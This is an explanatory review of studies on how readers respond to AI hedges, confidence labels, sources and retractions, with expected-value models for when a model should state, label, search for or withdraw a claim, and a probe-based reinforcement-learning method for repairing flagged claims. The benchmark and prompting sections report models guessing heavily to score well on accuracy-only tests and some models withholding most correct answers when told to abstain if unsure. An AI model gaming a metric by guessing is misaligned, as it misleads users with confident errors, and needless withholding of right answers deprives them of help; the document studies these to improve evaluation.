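Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedges on 404 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. Each worker answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and could use any other resource. One of the four groups had no AI, and the other three saw answers from a fictional search assistant that was right on four of the eight questions. For two of these three groups, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me…") and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems like…").

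| Group | Accuracy | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 52.2% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 59.9% |
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 35.3% |

The last row shows how often people reached the same answers on their own. First-person hedges raised accuracy by almost nine points, apparently by reducing overreliance, since agreement with right answers hardly changed. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant.

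People without AI did best, but only because this AI was wrong so often. By the formula above, the unhedged AI would start to help readers once it was right about 75% of the time, and the AI with first-person hedges would do so once it was right about 58% of the time. This assumes readers would treat a more accurate AI the same way.

The hedges appeared on both right and wrong answers, so a model with better confidence signals could place them better, though the gain might be modest. Participants agreed with wrong answers 48% of the time when there was a first-person hedge and 56% of the time when there wasn't. They checked hedged answers more often, reporting an internet search for 34% of them and 23% of unhedged ones. Participants who saw hedges were also less willing to use the system again than those who saw none.

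The exact wording also matters. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after many different opening phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". These rates vary far more than agreement did in the medical experiment, where the answers also came with supporting text and links.

### Marks on words, reasoning steps and whole answers

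Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used a similar medical task to compare labels at three levels of detail. Their 192 participants came from Prolific, another crowdsourcing site. Most had a university degree, and none worked in medicine. Everyone saw the same eight answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong, and could open the links in them or search the web. Each of four groups of 48 saw a different display:

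- No uncertainty information.
- A bar showing one uncertainty score for the whole answer.
- A diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score (the relation level).
- Red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability (the token level).

| Display | Agreement | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
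|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Relation | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Token | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Token-level shading made participants agree with the AI more often. Agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so accuracy did not improve. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same behaviour would raise accuracy from about 79% to 84% because agreeing would usually be correct, even though readers would be no better at spotting errors.

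The relation-level diagram left agreement almost unchanged, but it led participants to check outside sources less often. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool had summarised "all key information".

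In the relation group, participants searched the web on 34% of the questions that the AI got wrong but only 16% of those it got right. The group with no labels showed no significant difference. Many of the searches that the diagram prevented may, then, have been ones that would only have confirmed a right answer. However, the better-targeted searches did not produce more right answers.

The bar and the diagram both made participants less confident in their own answers, but neither changed their confidence in the AI's answers. No display had a significant effect on accuracy or on the time people took.

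The level of detail may not be the only cause of these differences. The shading used token probabilities, while the bar and the diagram used stated confidence, and the diagram also reorganised the argument. The researchers did not select answers for the accuracy of their uncertainty scores, so some wrong answers had low uncertainty scores. More accurate scores might have led readers to behave differently.

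The 2026 experiment narrows the earlier finding without overturning it. A blunt first-person hedge reduced overreliance in 2024. Villavicencio and colleagues found that scores, diagrams and shading did not, but they did not test a first-person hedge. Their participants also had less overreliance to correct, since those without labels agreed with 52% of the wrong answers, compared with 67% in 2024. Many said they already knew that AI makes mistakes, which may explain the lower rate, but the two groups of workers differed in other ways too.

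### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Most answers include supporting text, which can influence readers more than a label does. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Prolific workers eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were told not to do their own searches.

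| Theta's response | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources were the only addition that increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers.

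Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, those who opened at least one link still answered incorrectly most of the time, but they were right more often than those who opened none (37% versus 24%). The links may not explain the whole difference, because participants chose whether to open them.

Participants also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70% of the time) than when it was consistent (83%). One response from Theta, for example, included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

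All three experiments used paid crowd workers in sessions that typically lasted 15 to 24 minutes. Participants didn't have to act on the medical advice, and eight questions were too few for them to learn how often a system's hedged answers are wrong. Someone who uses the same assistant every day might learn to trust its labels or to ignore them.

### What readers think a confidence label means

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who use AI chatbots and found that they understood a label such as "85% confident" in several incompatible ways. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that high confidence meant "you double-checked, you verified", so no further checking was needed. Several switched between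 interpretations during the interview.

The researchers then showed each of 5,151 American AI users from YouGov's online panel one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, a physics calculation or a drug dose. Most participants also saw a high or low confidence label, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 on average and those labeled low-confidence at 3.62. Correct and incorrect answers received almost exactly those same averages, respectively. The label therefore affected ratings about as much as actual correctness did, and both effects were small. Even answers labeled low-confidence scored above the midpoint. These are ratings of a single screenshot in a survey that took about six minutes, so they do not show what people would do with the answer.

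Labels can also affect trust in the system as a whole. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), all six ways of displaying factuality scores made people trust the model more than an answer without scores did. Trust rose among people who had doubted the answer and fell among those who had believed it. Some of this convergence would probably occur without labels, because people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time.

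Readers can't use a label to tell which of the claims carrying it are wrong, even if they understand the label perfectly. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which confidence scores brought users' trust closer to the AI's reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate. To make a better decision about a particular claim, the reader usually has to check it.

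### Helping readers choose what to check

A long answer may contain more doubtful claims than a reader has time to check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people read biographies and explanations written by Qwen3-8B and highlight whatever seemed uncertain. The readers marked single words, whole sentences, long passages and apparent conflicts between sentences. Both very specific details and vague statements made them suspicious. Readers with little background knowledge often doubted a whole passage without being able to name a particular problem.

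U-Lens, the interface that Mei and colleagues built from these findings, groups doubtful content into items to inspect and ranks them. Each item comes with information to help judge the problem and options for what to do next. In the architect example, such an interface could put the birth year at the top of the list, show that repeated answers disagree and offer a search.

Eighteen people then used both U-Lens and a display with only confidence cues, with a limit on how much they could check. With U-Lens, they verified more efficiently, directed their effort better and reported a lower workload. The sample is small, and because the comparison tested the whole interface, it does not show whether the ranking, the explanations or the suggested actions helped most.

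### Whether unmarked text looks checked

If an interface highlights "1912" as uncertain and leaves "Lyon" plain, a reader may conclude that the city has been verified. Zhang and colleagues, who built the SpanUQ probe for scoring individual claims, warn against this inference. The risk is greatest for errors that a model makes consistently, because the probe scores them as certain.

The clearest evidence comes from news headlines. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 Mechanical Turk workers 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried a tag saying that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the average accuracy rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. But the average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a tag, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. When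 the researchers asked some participants about the untagged headlines, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified them.

The effect was larger in a second experiment, which asked 1,568 workers whether they would share each headline and used a prominent "FALSE" stamp:

| | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps on some headlines |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines with a stamp | – | 16.1% would share |
| False headlines without a stamp | 29.8% would share | 36.2% would share |
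| True headlines without a stamp | 40.9% would share | 44.5% would share |

Participants had good reason to trust unstamped headlines more. They knew that fact-checkers had examined three quarters of the headlines and stamped the false ones. Of the 20 headlines without a stamp, 16 were true, compared with half of the full set. But that trust also made the four false headlines, which had not been checked, more persuasive.

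Highlighted AI text creates a similar problem. Based on the human check of SpanUQ, an interface that highlighted the most uncertain fifth of claims would leave about 45% of the errors unmarked. Readers would have reason to trust the unmarked text somewhat more, but not to treat it as verified.

Evidence that readers of AI answers make this mistake is limited. In the 2024 hedging experiment, participants who saw impersonal hedges on some answers agreed with 67% of the unhedged wrong answers, the same share as people who saw no hedges. With first-person hedges the share was 56%, so those hedges may have made people more cautious in general. Token-level shading increased agreement in the 2026 experiment, possibly because it reassured readers about the unshaded words, but the experiment did not test this. A participant in a study of *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a tool that highlights fallacies on web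 pages, raised the concern that people might assume the rest of the text was fine.

Results for other kinds of label are mixed. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that labels on AI-generated images made people more susceptible to misinformation that came with unlabelled images. It notes that an earlier study of AI labels on headlines found no such effect.

Pennycook and colleagues eliminated the implied truth effect by adding "TRUE" stamps to headlines that had passed a check, which made it clear that unstamped headlines had not been checked. An AI interface could likewise mark which claims it has compared with a source, which it doubts and which it has not checked. A high confidence score would not justify the "checked" mark, because it involves no comparison with evidence. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) offers some support for this approach. Readers were better at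 telling true passages from fabricated ones when they saw an indicator of how much of the text had passed verification than when they saw a plain AI label.

### How readers respond to retractions

Few experiments seem to have examined how readers respond when an AI withdraws its own claim. It is therefore unclear whether someone who reads "The architect was born in 1912. On reflection, I have no good grounds for that year" stops using the year, looks it up or stops trusting the rest of the answer.

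The closest evidence comes from 2024 sessions in which Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT sometimes changed its answer when participants challenged it or asked again. Several people became less confident as a result, and one said, "I don't trust it as much." The changes also prompted closer checking. After ChatGPT dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and then to 2006, one participant asked about the individual facts over three more rounds and reached the right answer. ChatGPT often changed its answer without admitting an error, so an explicit retraction might affect readers differently.

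In the screenshot experiment, Warren and colleagues told participants whether the chatbot had been right. Among people who had seen a confidence label, trust fell by 1.42 points on the five-point scale after a wrong answer and rose by 0.45 after a right one. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell more when the label had expressed high confidence. A model that states a year flatly and then retracts it may therefore lose more trust than one that wrote "possibly" from the start. However, the researchers revealed the error, and readers might give an AI some credit for admitting a mistake itself.

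A retraction may also come too late to change a reader's mind. *Iffy-Or-Not* cites evidence that people resist correction once they have formed a belief. An experiment on AI retractions would need to measure both whether readers still use the withdrawn claim and how much they trust the system. It would also need to include retractions of true claims, since a reader who accepts one of those gives up a true belief.

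## Choosing between retracting, verifying and labelling

Retracting a true claim does harm, but leaving a false one in place may do more. A search can often show whether the claim is true, but it takes time and money. The best response to a flag therefore depends on how likely the claim is to be true, how much damage an error would do, and how slow and expensive a search would be.

### Expected values

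One way to combine these is to multiply each outcome's value by its probability and add the results. The values below are illustrative, and a developer would choose different ones for a medical assistant than for a quiz game. A true claim stated plainly is worth 1.

| Response | Value if the claim is true | Value if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Plain claim | 1 | −4 |
| Claim with an uncertainty label | 0.7 | −0.8 |
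| Search | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Omission or retraction | 0 | 0 |

Searching reduces the payoff by 0.3 and always shows correctly whether a claim is true. The model then states true claims plainly and removes false ones, so a false claim changes the payoff only by the 0.3 reduction.

If p is the probability that the claim is true, the expected values are

plain claim = p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

label = 0.7p − 0.8(1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.8

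search = p − 0.3

omission or retraction = 0

| Probability that the claim is true | Plain claim | Label | Search | Omission or retraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | **0.75** | 0.625 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 60% | −1.00 | 0.10 | **0.30** | 0 |
| 20% | −3.00 | −0.50 | −0.10 | **0** |

If a claim is 95% likely to be true, the model should state it plainly, because errors are too rare at that level to justify a search. At 60% it should search. At 20% it should drop the claim without searching, because a search would usually lead to removing it anyway. With these values, searching is the best response between 30% and 92.5%.

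Labelling is the best choice when searching carries a high penalty or is impossible. If the penalty for a search is 0.6 instead of 0.3, searching has a net value of zero for a claim that is 60% likely to be correct, while labelling has a value of 0.10. Without a search tool, labelling is the best choice for claims that are between about 53% and 91% likely to be correct.

### How much depends on the assumptions

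The 20% case changes if the search can also supply the right answer. A register entry that rules out 1912 would normally give the architect's real birth year. If it always did, the search would be worth 0.70 at any probability, and the model should search even at 20%. Retraction is the best response at 20% only if the model can't easily find a replacement.

Real searches also make mistakes. Suppose the search reaches the wrong verdict one time in ten, confirming some false claims and removing some true ones. At 60% its value becomes

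0.9 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.08

which is slightly less than the label's 0.10.

With these values, the model should retract the claim without replacing it from memory. When Gemma 3 27B replaced its own wrong trivia answers, only about a third of the new ones were right. At that rate, a plain replacement has an expected value of −2.33 and a labelled one has an expected value of −0.30.

The example also gives omission and retraction the same value, although a reader sees only the retraction. If the trust lost by admitting a mistake lowered the value of retraction by 0.5, a model choosing between retracting a claim and leaving it in place should retract when the claim is less than 70% likely to be true, instead of less than 80%.

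Overconfidence does more damage than any of these. Suppose that only 75% of the claims a model scores at 95% are true. A model that relies on the score will state these claims plainly. The score implies an average gain of 0.75 per claim, but the model will lose an average of 0.25, whereas searching would have gained 0.45. Rescaling can correct such scores if the new claims resemble the ones researchers tested.

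Rescaling to 75% still doesn't show which quarter of the claims are false. If a signal could identify them, the model could state the true claims plainly and omit the false ones, averaging 0.75 per claim without any searches. In this example, perfect discrimination adds 0.30 per claim to what good calibration achieves.

### Confidence targets

If the only choice is between stating a claim and omitting it, the rule reduces to one threshold. When a true claim is worth 1 and a false one costs c, stating the claim is better if

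p − c(1 − p) > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c)

An error penalty of 1 gives a confidence threshold of 50%, a penalty of 4 gives 80%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess.

Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that test designers should pick a confidence threshold t and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is higher. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If t is 75%, the penalty is three points. Several exams for people have used this kind of penalty, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

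The designer has to state the penalty because a model otherwise has no information about how serious an error is. If the penalty is secret, its size will determine which model scores best, with small penalties favoring models that guess more and large ones favoring models that guess less. If the question gives the penalty, one model can adapt to it and score best whatever its size. Kalai and colleagues want to change the major existing tests instead of adding another test for hallucination. Of the ten popular tests they reviewed, only one gave any credit for "I don't know", and it could still score that reply below an answer with factual errors.

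*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of counting only right answers. With no instruction about guessing, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of 4,326 SimpleQA questions right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. When told to make its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. A test of accuracy alone would reward this change, although right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and wrong answers by 55.9. Guessing makes the model worse overall if a wrong answer does more than about a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good.

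The same study tested four larger models with and without a simple check. In the check, the model answered twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The last three columns subtract one point for every wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy, without check → with check | Penalty not stated, no check | Penalty stated, no check | Penalty stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
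| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When each error lost a point, however, the check raised every model's score. Stating the penalty also raised scores on its own, which suggests that the models adjusted to it, but they adjusted far too little. With penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

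Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users seldom state a confidence threshold in ordinary prompts. Their scoring also has no category for hedged answers, so "Possibly in 1912" must count as right, wrong or an abstention. Training on such a test can therefore teach a model when to omit a claim but not how to label one.

A developer can still put the payoffs in a prompt. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, offered models 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, which makes answering worthwhile above 70%. They also asked for a confidence score and added five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. After each abstention they asked for a best guess anyway, to find out whether the model had withheld a right answer. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA:

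| Method | Questions answered | Answers given that were wrong | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 97% | 53% | 99% |
| "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 47% |
| Payoffs, confidence and principles | 56% | 36% | 81% |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 82% |

When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the model had to choose its own threshold, and it withheld more than half of its right answers. Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of the questions under that instruction. Stating the payoffs avoided this. For GPT-5 mini, however, doing so worked no better than a cut-off on stated confidence, set so that the model answered the same number of questions. For Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-3-8B, the full prompt did better than the cut-off.

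### What speakers owe their listeners

Expected-value calculations leave out whether the speaker was entitled to make the claim. Zong and colleagues describe an injured person who asks how long they have to file a complaint and is told "a year". A friend who has just filed a case in the same court might reasonably give that answer, but one who has only watched legal dramas on television should say "I don't know", even if the deadline really is a year.

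The philosopher Timothy Williamson explains such cases with the norm that people should assert only what they know. Under this norm, it would be improper to tell someone flatly before a lottery draw that their ticket will lose, although this is almost certainly true. A rule that penalizes a false claim four times as much as it rewards a true one permits a plain claim at 80% confidence, whereas Williamson's norm forbids the claim at any probability if the speaker doesn't know it. Other philosophers think that reasonable belief is enough, which brings the norm closer to a threshold.

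Labelling a claim as uncertain can satisfy the norm of asserting only what one knows. Someone who doesn't know that a person was born in 1912 may still know that 1912 is a possible year, and can say that instead. It is harder to tell when a language model meets the norm, because its confidence signals disagree and none of them measures knowledge directly.

According to the philosopher John MacFarlane, retracting an assertion cancels the commitment that came with it. The speaker no longer has to defend the claim, and listeners may no longer rely on the speaker's word for it. MacFarlane also holds that speakers must retract a claim that is untrue when judged from their present position, even if they had good reason to make it at the time, so a retraction is not always an admission of carelessness.

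The two norms differ on lucky guesses. If a model guesses 1912 and the architect was born that year, the model has broken Williamson's norm but has no duty under MacFarlane's to take the claim back. A flag is stronger evidence that the model doesn't know the year than that the year is wrong, which is another reason to prefer "I have no good grounds for that year" to "That year is wrong".

MacFarlane's account also covers hedged claims. If a model writes "possibly in 1912" and then finds a register entry for 1921, it should retract the claim, even though it was hedged and was reasonable before the search.

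### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from errors such as a wrong medication dose (OpenAI, 2025). According to Kalai and colleagues, the December 2025 version ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. The latest changes, made on 18 August 2026, include clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises and a new section, "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

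The first Model Spec, from May 2024, had a finer ranking. It put a confident right answer first, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. The illustrative values above follow the same order.

A model can't decide when to answer from a ranking of outcomes alone. If a correct answer ranks above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, the penalty for an error could still be 0.01, which would justify guessing at 1% confidence, or 99, which would require 99% confidence. Kalai and colleagues call the ranking vague for this reason, and they make it precise by stating the penalties.

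Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance where relevant, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. This is close to faithful uncertainty and favours labelling over silence when the model has a plausible but doubtful answer. The constitution also asks Claude to be honest about what it did and did not do and any mistakes it made, which covers retractions and agents' reports of their own work. It sets no numerical threshold, so developers still have to decide how much an error matters in each application.

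### Leaving doubtful claims out

Omitting a claim protects readers who would ignore a warning. Kalai and colleagues say that in many applications it may be better to withhold answers with very low confidence than to trust users to heed a confidence score. Omission also suits cases where an error could do serious harm and the reader cannot check the claim.

As a general policy, omission is expensive because confidence signals separate true claims from false ones imperfectly. Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with almost perfectly calibrated scores and an AUROC of 0.71. They then raised the threshold until wrong answers made up 5% of all questions, which meant discarding 52% of the right answers. Per 100 questions, that works out as follows:

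| | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Omit low-confidence answers | 36 | 5 | 59 |

The model withholds 39 right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones, so about two thirds of what it withholds is correct. Of the 41 answers it still gives, 5 are wrong, or about 12%. To cut that share to 5% with the score distributions that Yona and colleagues used, the model would have to discard about 97% of its right answers, although this figure depends heavily on the shape they assumed for the highest scores.

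Better discrimination between right and wrong answers would help, but better calibration would not, since the simulated scores were already calibrated. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the usual range for factual questions, reaching the original target would still mean discarding about 28% of the right answers. The loss falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. Yona and colleagues want researchers to report how many right answers a method keeps at a fixed error rate, because any model can reduce its errors by refusing more often.

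In the simulation, omitting those 59 answers is better than stating them plainly whenever the penalty for an error is more than about twice the value of a right answer. With a penalty of 4, answering everything loses 0.25 per question, while the stricter policy gains 0.16.

Whether the model should label the 59 answers instead depends on how much readers discount labelled claims. The illustrative values assume that a label removes four fifths of the harm from a false claim, in which case labelling the answers would add 0.11 per question. In the 2024 hedging experiment by Kim and colleagues, readers accepted 48% of wrong answers that carried a first-person hedge, compared with 67% among people who saw no hedges. If harm falls in proportion to acceptance, a labelled false claim does about 2.9 units of harm instead of 0.8. Labelling the 59 answers would then subtract about 0.3 per question,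 and omitting them would be better.

### Labelling doubtful claims

This calculation leaves out that a label showing the model's confidence lets readers decide for themselves whether a claim is reliable enough to use. Someone writing a pub quiz may be happy to use a year that is 60% likely to be right, while someone writing an encyclopedia needs to check it. Omitting the year applies the same threshold to both and leaves them with nothing to use or check. But a label helps only if it conveys roughly how likely the claim is to be true, which most models' hedges don't do reliably.

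Yona and colleagues compare a good label to a doctor's distinction between a firm diagnosis and a hypothesis that still needs testing. Patients trust such a doctor without expecting the doctor to always be right. Yona and colleagues add that honest labels matter more as models improve, because people find it harder to verify the models' answers independently.

They also consider the objection that users prefer decisive answers and may mistake hedging for incompetence. They reply in part that labels belong on factual claims, not in fiction or other creative work. This only partly answers the objection, because the hedges that put off participants in the 2024 experiment were on factual answers. A developer competing for users has some reason to avoid labels even where they would help.

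Another objection is that labels may be temporary. If models encode the truth in their hidden states, better probes could one day separate right answers from wrong ones well enough to make hedging rare. Yona and colleagues support that research but doubt that one representation of truth covers all obscure facts. Existing probes transfer poorly between subjects, which partly supports their doubt but doesn't rule out a better method.

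### Searching for everything

If a model can look up every claim, it may not need a confidence signal at all. The illustrative values support this when searches are cheap. A perfect search that costs k is better than a plain claim whenever

p < 1 − k/4

With k at 0.3, the model should search when its confidence in a claim is below 92.5%. If k falls to 0.04, that threshold rises to 99%. Searching for every claim can also catch errors that the flags miss, such as a wrong year that the model repeats with complete confidence.

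Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, separate three questions that this argument runs together:

- Need: would the model's answer be unsatisfactory without the tool?
- Utility: how much does the tool improve or worsen the answer? They measure this as the score with the tool minus the score without it.
- Affordability: is the improvement worth the cost? If a budget allows only K calls, the model should spend them on the K largest improvements.

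The need for a tool limits its utility, because a tool can't improve a perfect answer. But a tool can fail to help even when it's needed, for example if a search returns pages about another architect of the same name.

Wu and colleagues asked seven models to describe 500 entities taken from real chat logs, and used a language model to judge how factual the descriptions were. The last column shows what the score would have been if someone had known in advance which questions a search would help with.

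| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

These results partly support searching every time. For all seven models, this did at least as well as letting the model decide when to search, and it did much better for Mistral, which never searched when left to decide. For GPT-5.5, however, it raised the score by only 0.01.

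Many of the searches were wasted or harmful. GPT-OSS-120B already described 150 of the 500 entities well from memory, and searching made 48 of those descriptions worse. Searching improved 154 of the other 350. Overall, 58% of the 500 descriptions stayed in the same rating band.

Choosing in hindsight whether to search for each question scored 5 to 13 points higher than always searching, while using a search on only 39% to 61% of questions. That gap overstates what a better policy could achieve, because nobody can know a search's result before making it, and because picking the higher of two scores counts some random variation as a gain.

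A realistic policy has to predict which searches will help. Wu and colleagues found that need is much easier to predict than utility. They trained small classifiers on the hidden states of the six open models. The classifiers for need usually beat the models' own judgements of whether they needed help, but the classifiers for utility did not reliably identify the most useful calls. Need depends only on the model and the question, whereas utility also depends on what the search will return and how well the model will use it.

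With searches allowed on 40% of questions, selecting those questions by predicted need instead of by the models' own decisions raised Gemma3-27B's score from 0.67 to 0.71 and Qwen-3-30B-IT's from 0.74 to 0.78. The comparison somewhat favours the ranking because it covered all the questions, while the models' own searches went to the first questions for which they asked to search, until they reached the limit.

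When a model can check only some claims, the least certain one is not always the best to check. In the illustrative example, a search improves most on the next-best response when confidence in the claim is about 53%, where labelling and omission are equally good. At 20%, dropping the claim is better than searching. If the search also supplies the right answer, however, checking the least certain claims helps most.

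Yona and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool still needs an estimate of its own confidence, both to decide when to search and to weigh the results against what it has learned. A model that always searches still has to weigh the results. If one web page gives a date as 1921 and the model has seen 1912 in many biographies, it needs a measure of its confidence in 1912 to judge whether the page is a correction or a mistake.

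Searching can't answer some questions because no source records the answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a test that counts only right answers still rewards guessing after a search has failed. A developer who makes a model search for every claim must therefore also decide what the model should write when it finds nothing, for example when no source gives an architect's birth year.

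## Training a model to act on its own flags

A model may not respond to a flag the way its developer intends. Fine-tuning on suitable examples has taught small models to retract wrong answers and hedge doubtful ones. Reinforcement learning requires a way to score the model's own responses, but no examples of good ones.

For each prompt, the model writes several responses. A program or another model gives each response a score, called the reward, and training updates the weights to make responses with higher rewards more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each response's reward with the group's average. Suppose four answers about the architect's birth year receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the first answer is 0.75 above it and becomes more likely, while the other three are 0.25 below it and become less likely.

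The model learns whatever earns the reward, which may not be what the developer wanted. Rewarding only right answers teaches it to guess, just as a test scored that way favours guessing.

### Using probes to reward repairs

In February 2026, Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to repair claims that probes of its hidden states flag. They first had Gemma write about 84,000 long answers on subjects such as biography, law and medicine. Technical errors left 77,000 usable answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out almost five million checkable claims in these and searched the web for evidence. It judged 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and could not settle the rest.

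These labels, and Gemini's grades of Gemma's attempted repairs, served to train four probes:

- A localisation probe finds where each claim starts and ends.
- A classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is unsupported.
- A retraction probe estimates whether a retraction withdraws the part that is wrong.
- A correction probe estimates whether a correction replaces the error with something true.

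Each round of reinforcement learning then has five steps:

1. Gemma writes an answer.
2. The localisation and classification probes flag every claim with a probability of at least 0.7 of being unsupported.
3. In a separate prompt, Gemma decides whether to maintain, retract or correct a flagged claim and writes a short passage that does so. It makes 32 attempts per claim.
4. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads each attempt, and the retraction or correction probe scores it from the copy's hidden states.
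5. An update makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely.

An unreadable attempt gets a penalty of 0.2, and a vague one gets no reward. Otherwise, the reward depends on the probe's score, up to 0.95 for a correction and about 0.6 for a retraction. Retractions get less because they are easier to write and tell the reader less. The system also adjusts the reward for retractions during training to keep the attempts near 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

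Before training, Gemma tried to correct unsupported claims more often than it retracted them, although it was better at retracting. Given 1.14 million unsupported claims, it tried to correct 48%, maintained 39% and retracted 13%. Only 15% of its corrections fixed the error, whereas 69% of its retractions withdrew the right thing. During training, Gemma learned to retract first and to correct later. After 60 steps, it properly retracted about 50% of the errors that the probes caught and fixed 3%. After 360 steps, it retracted 36% and fixed 17%.

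### Where the 58% reduction came from

On 999 new prompts, the best version of the system left 58% fewer unsupported claims than the original Gemma. This version picks the best of 32 attempts at each repair, inserts it into the answer after the flagged claim, and has Gemma continue from there. A claim counts as removed if it was properly retracted or corrected.

Ten of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer unsupported claims in the first place. Another 35 came from placing repairs in the text, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Only 13 came from the repairs resolving the flagged claims.

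The original Gemma wrote about 17.5 unsupported claims per answer. The trained model, with repairs in its text, wrote about 9.6. The probes detected 5.4 of those, and the repairs resolved 3.1. The system also changed 0.9 true claims, which count as new errors. That leaves 9.6 − 3.1 + 0.9 = 7.4, or 42% of the original number.

The probes help even without any training of the model. The figures below follow from the counts that Prasad and colleagues published, and each column gives percentage points of the total reduction:

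| System | Fewer errors before any repair | Fewer errors after earlier repairs | Errors resolved by repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma with probes | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31% |
| Trained, repairs kept out of the text | 10 | 0 | 21 | 31% |
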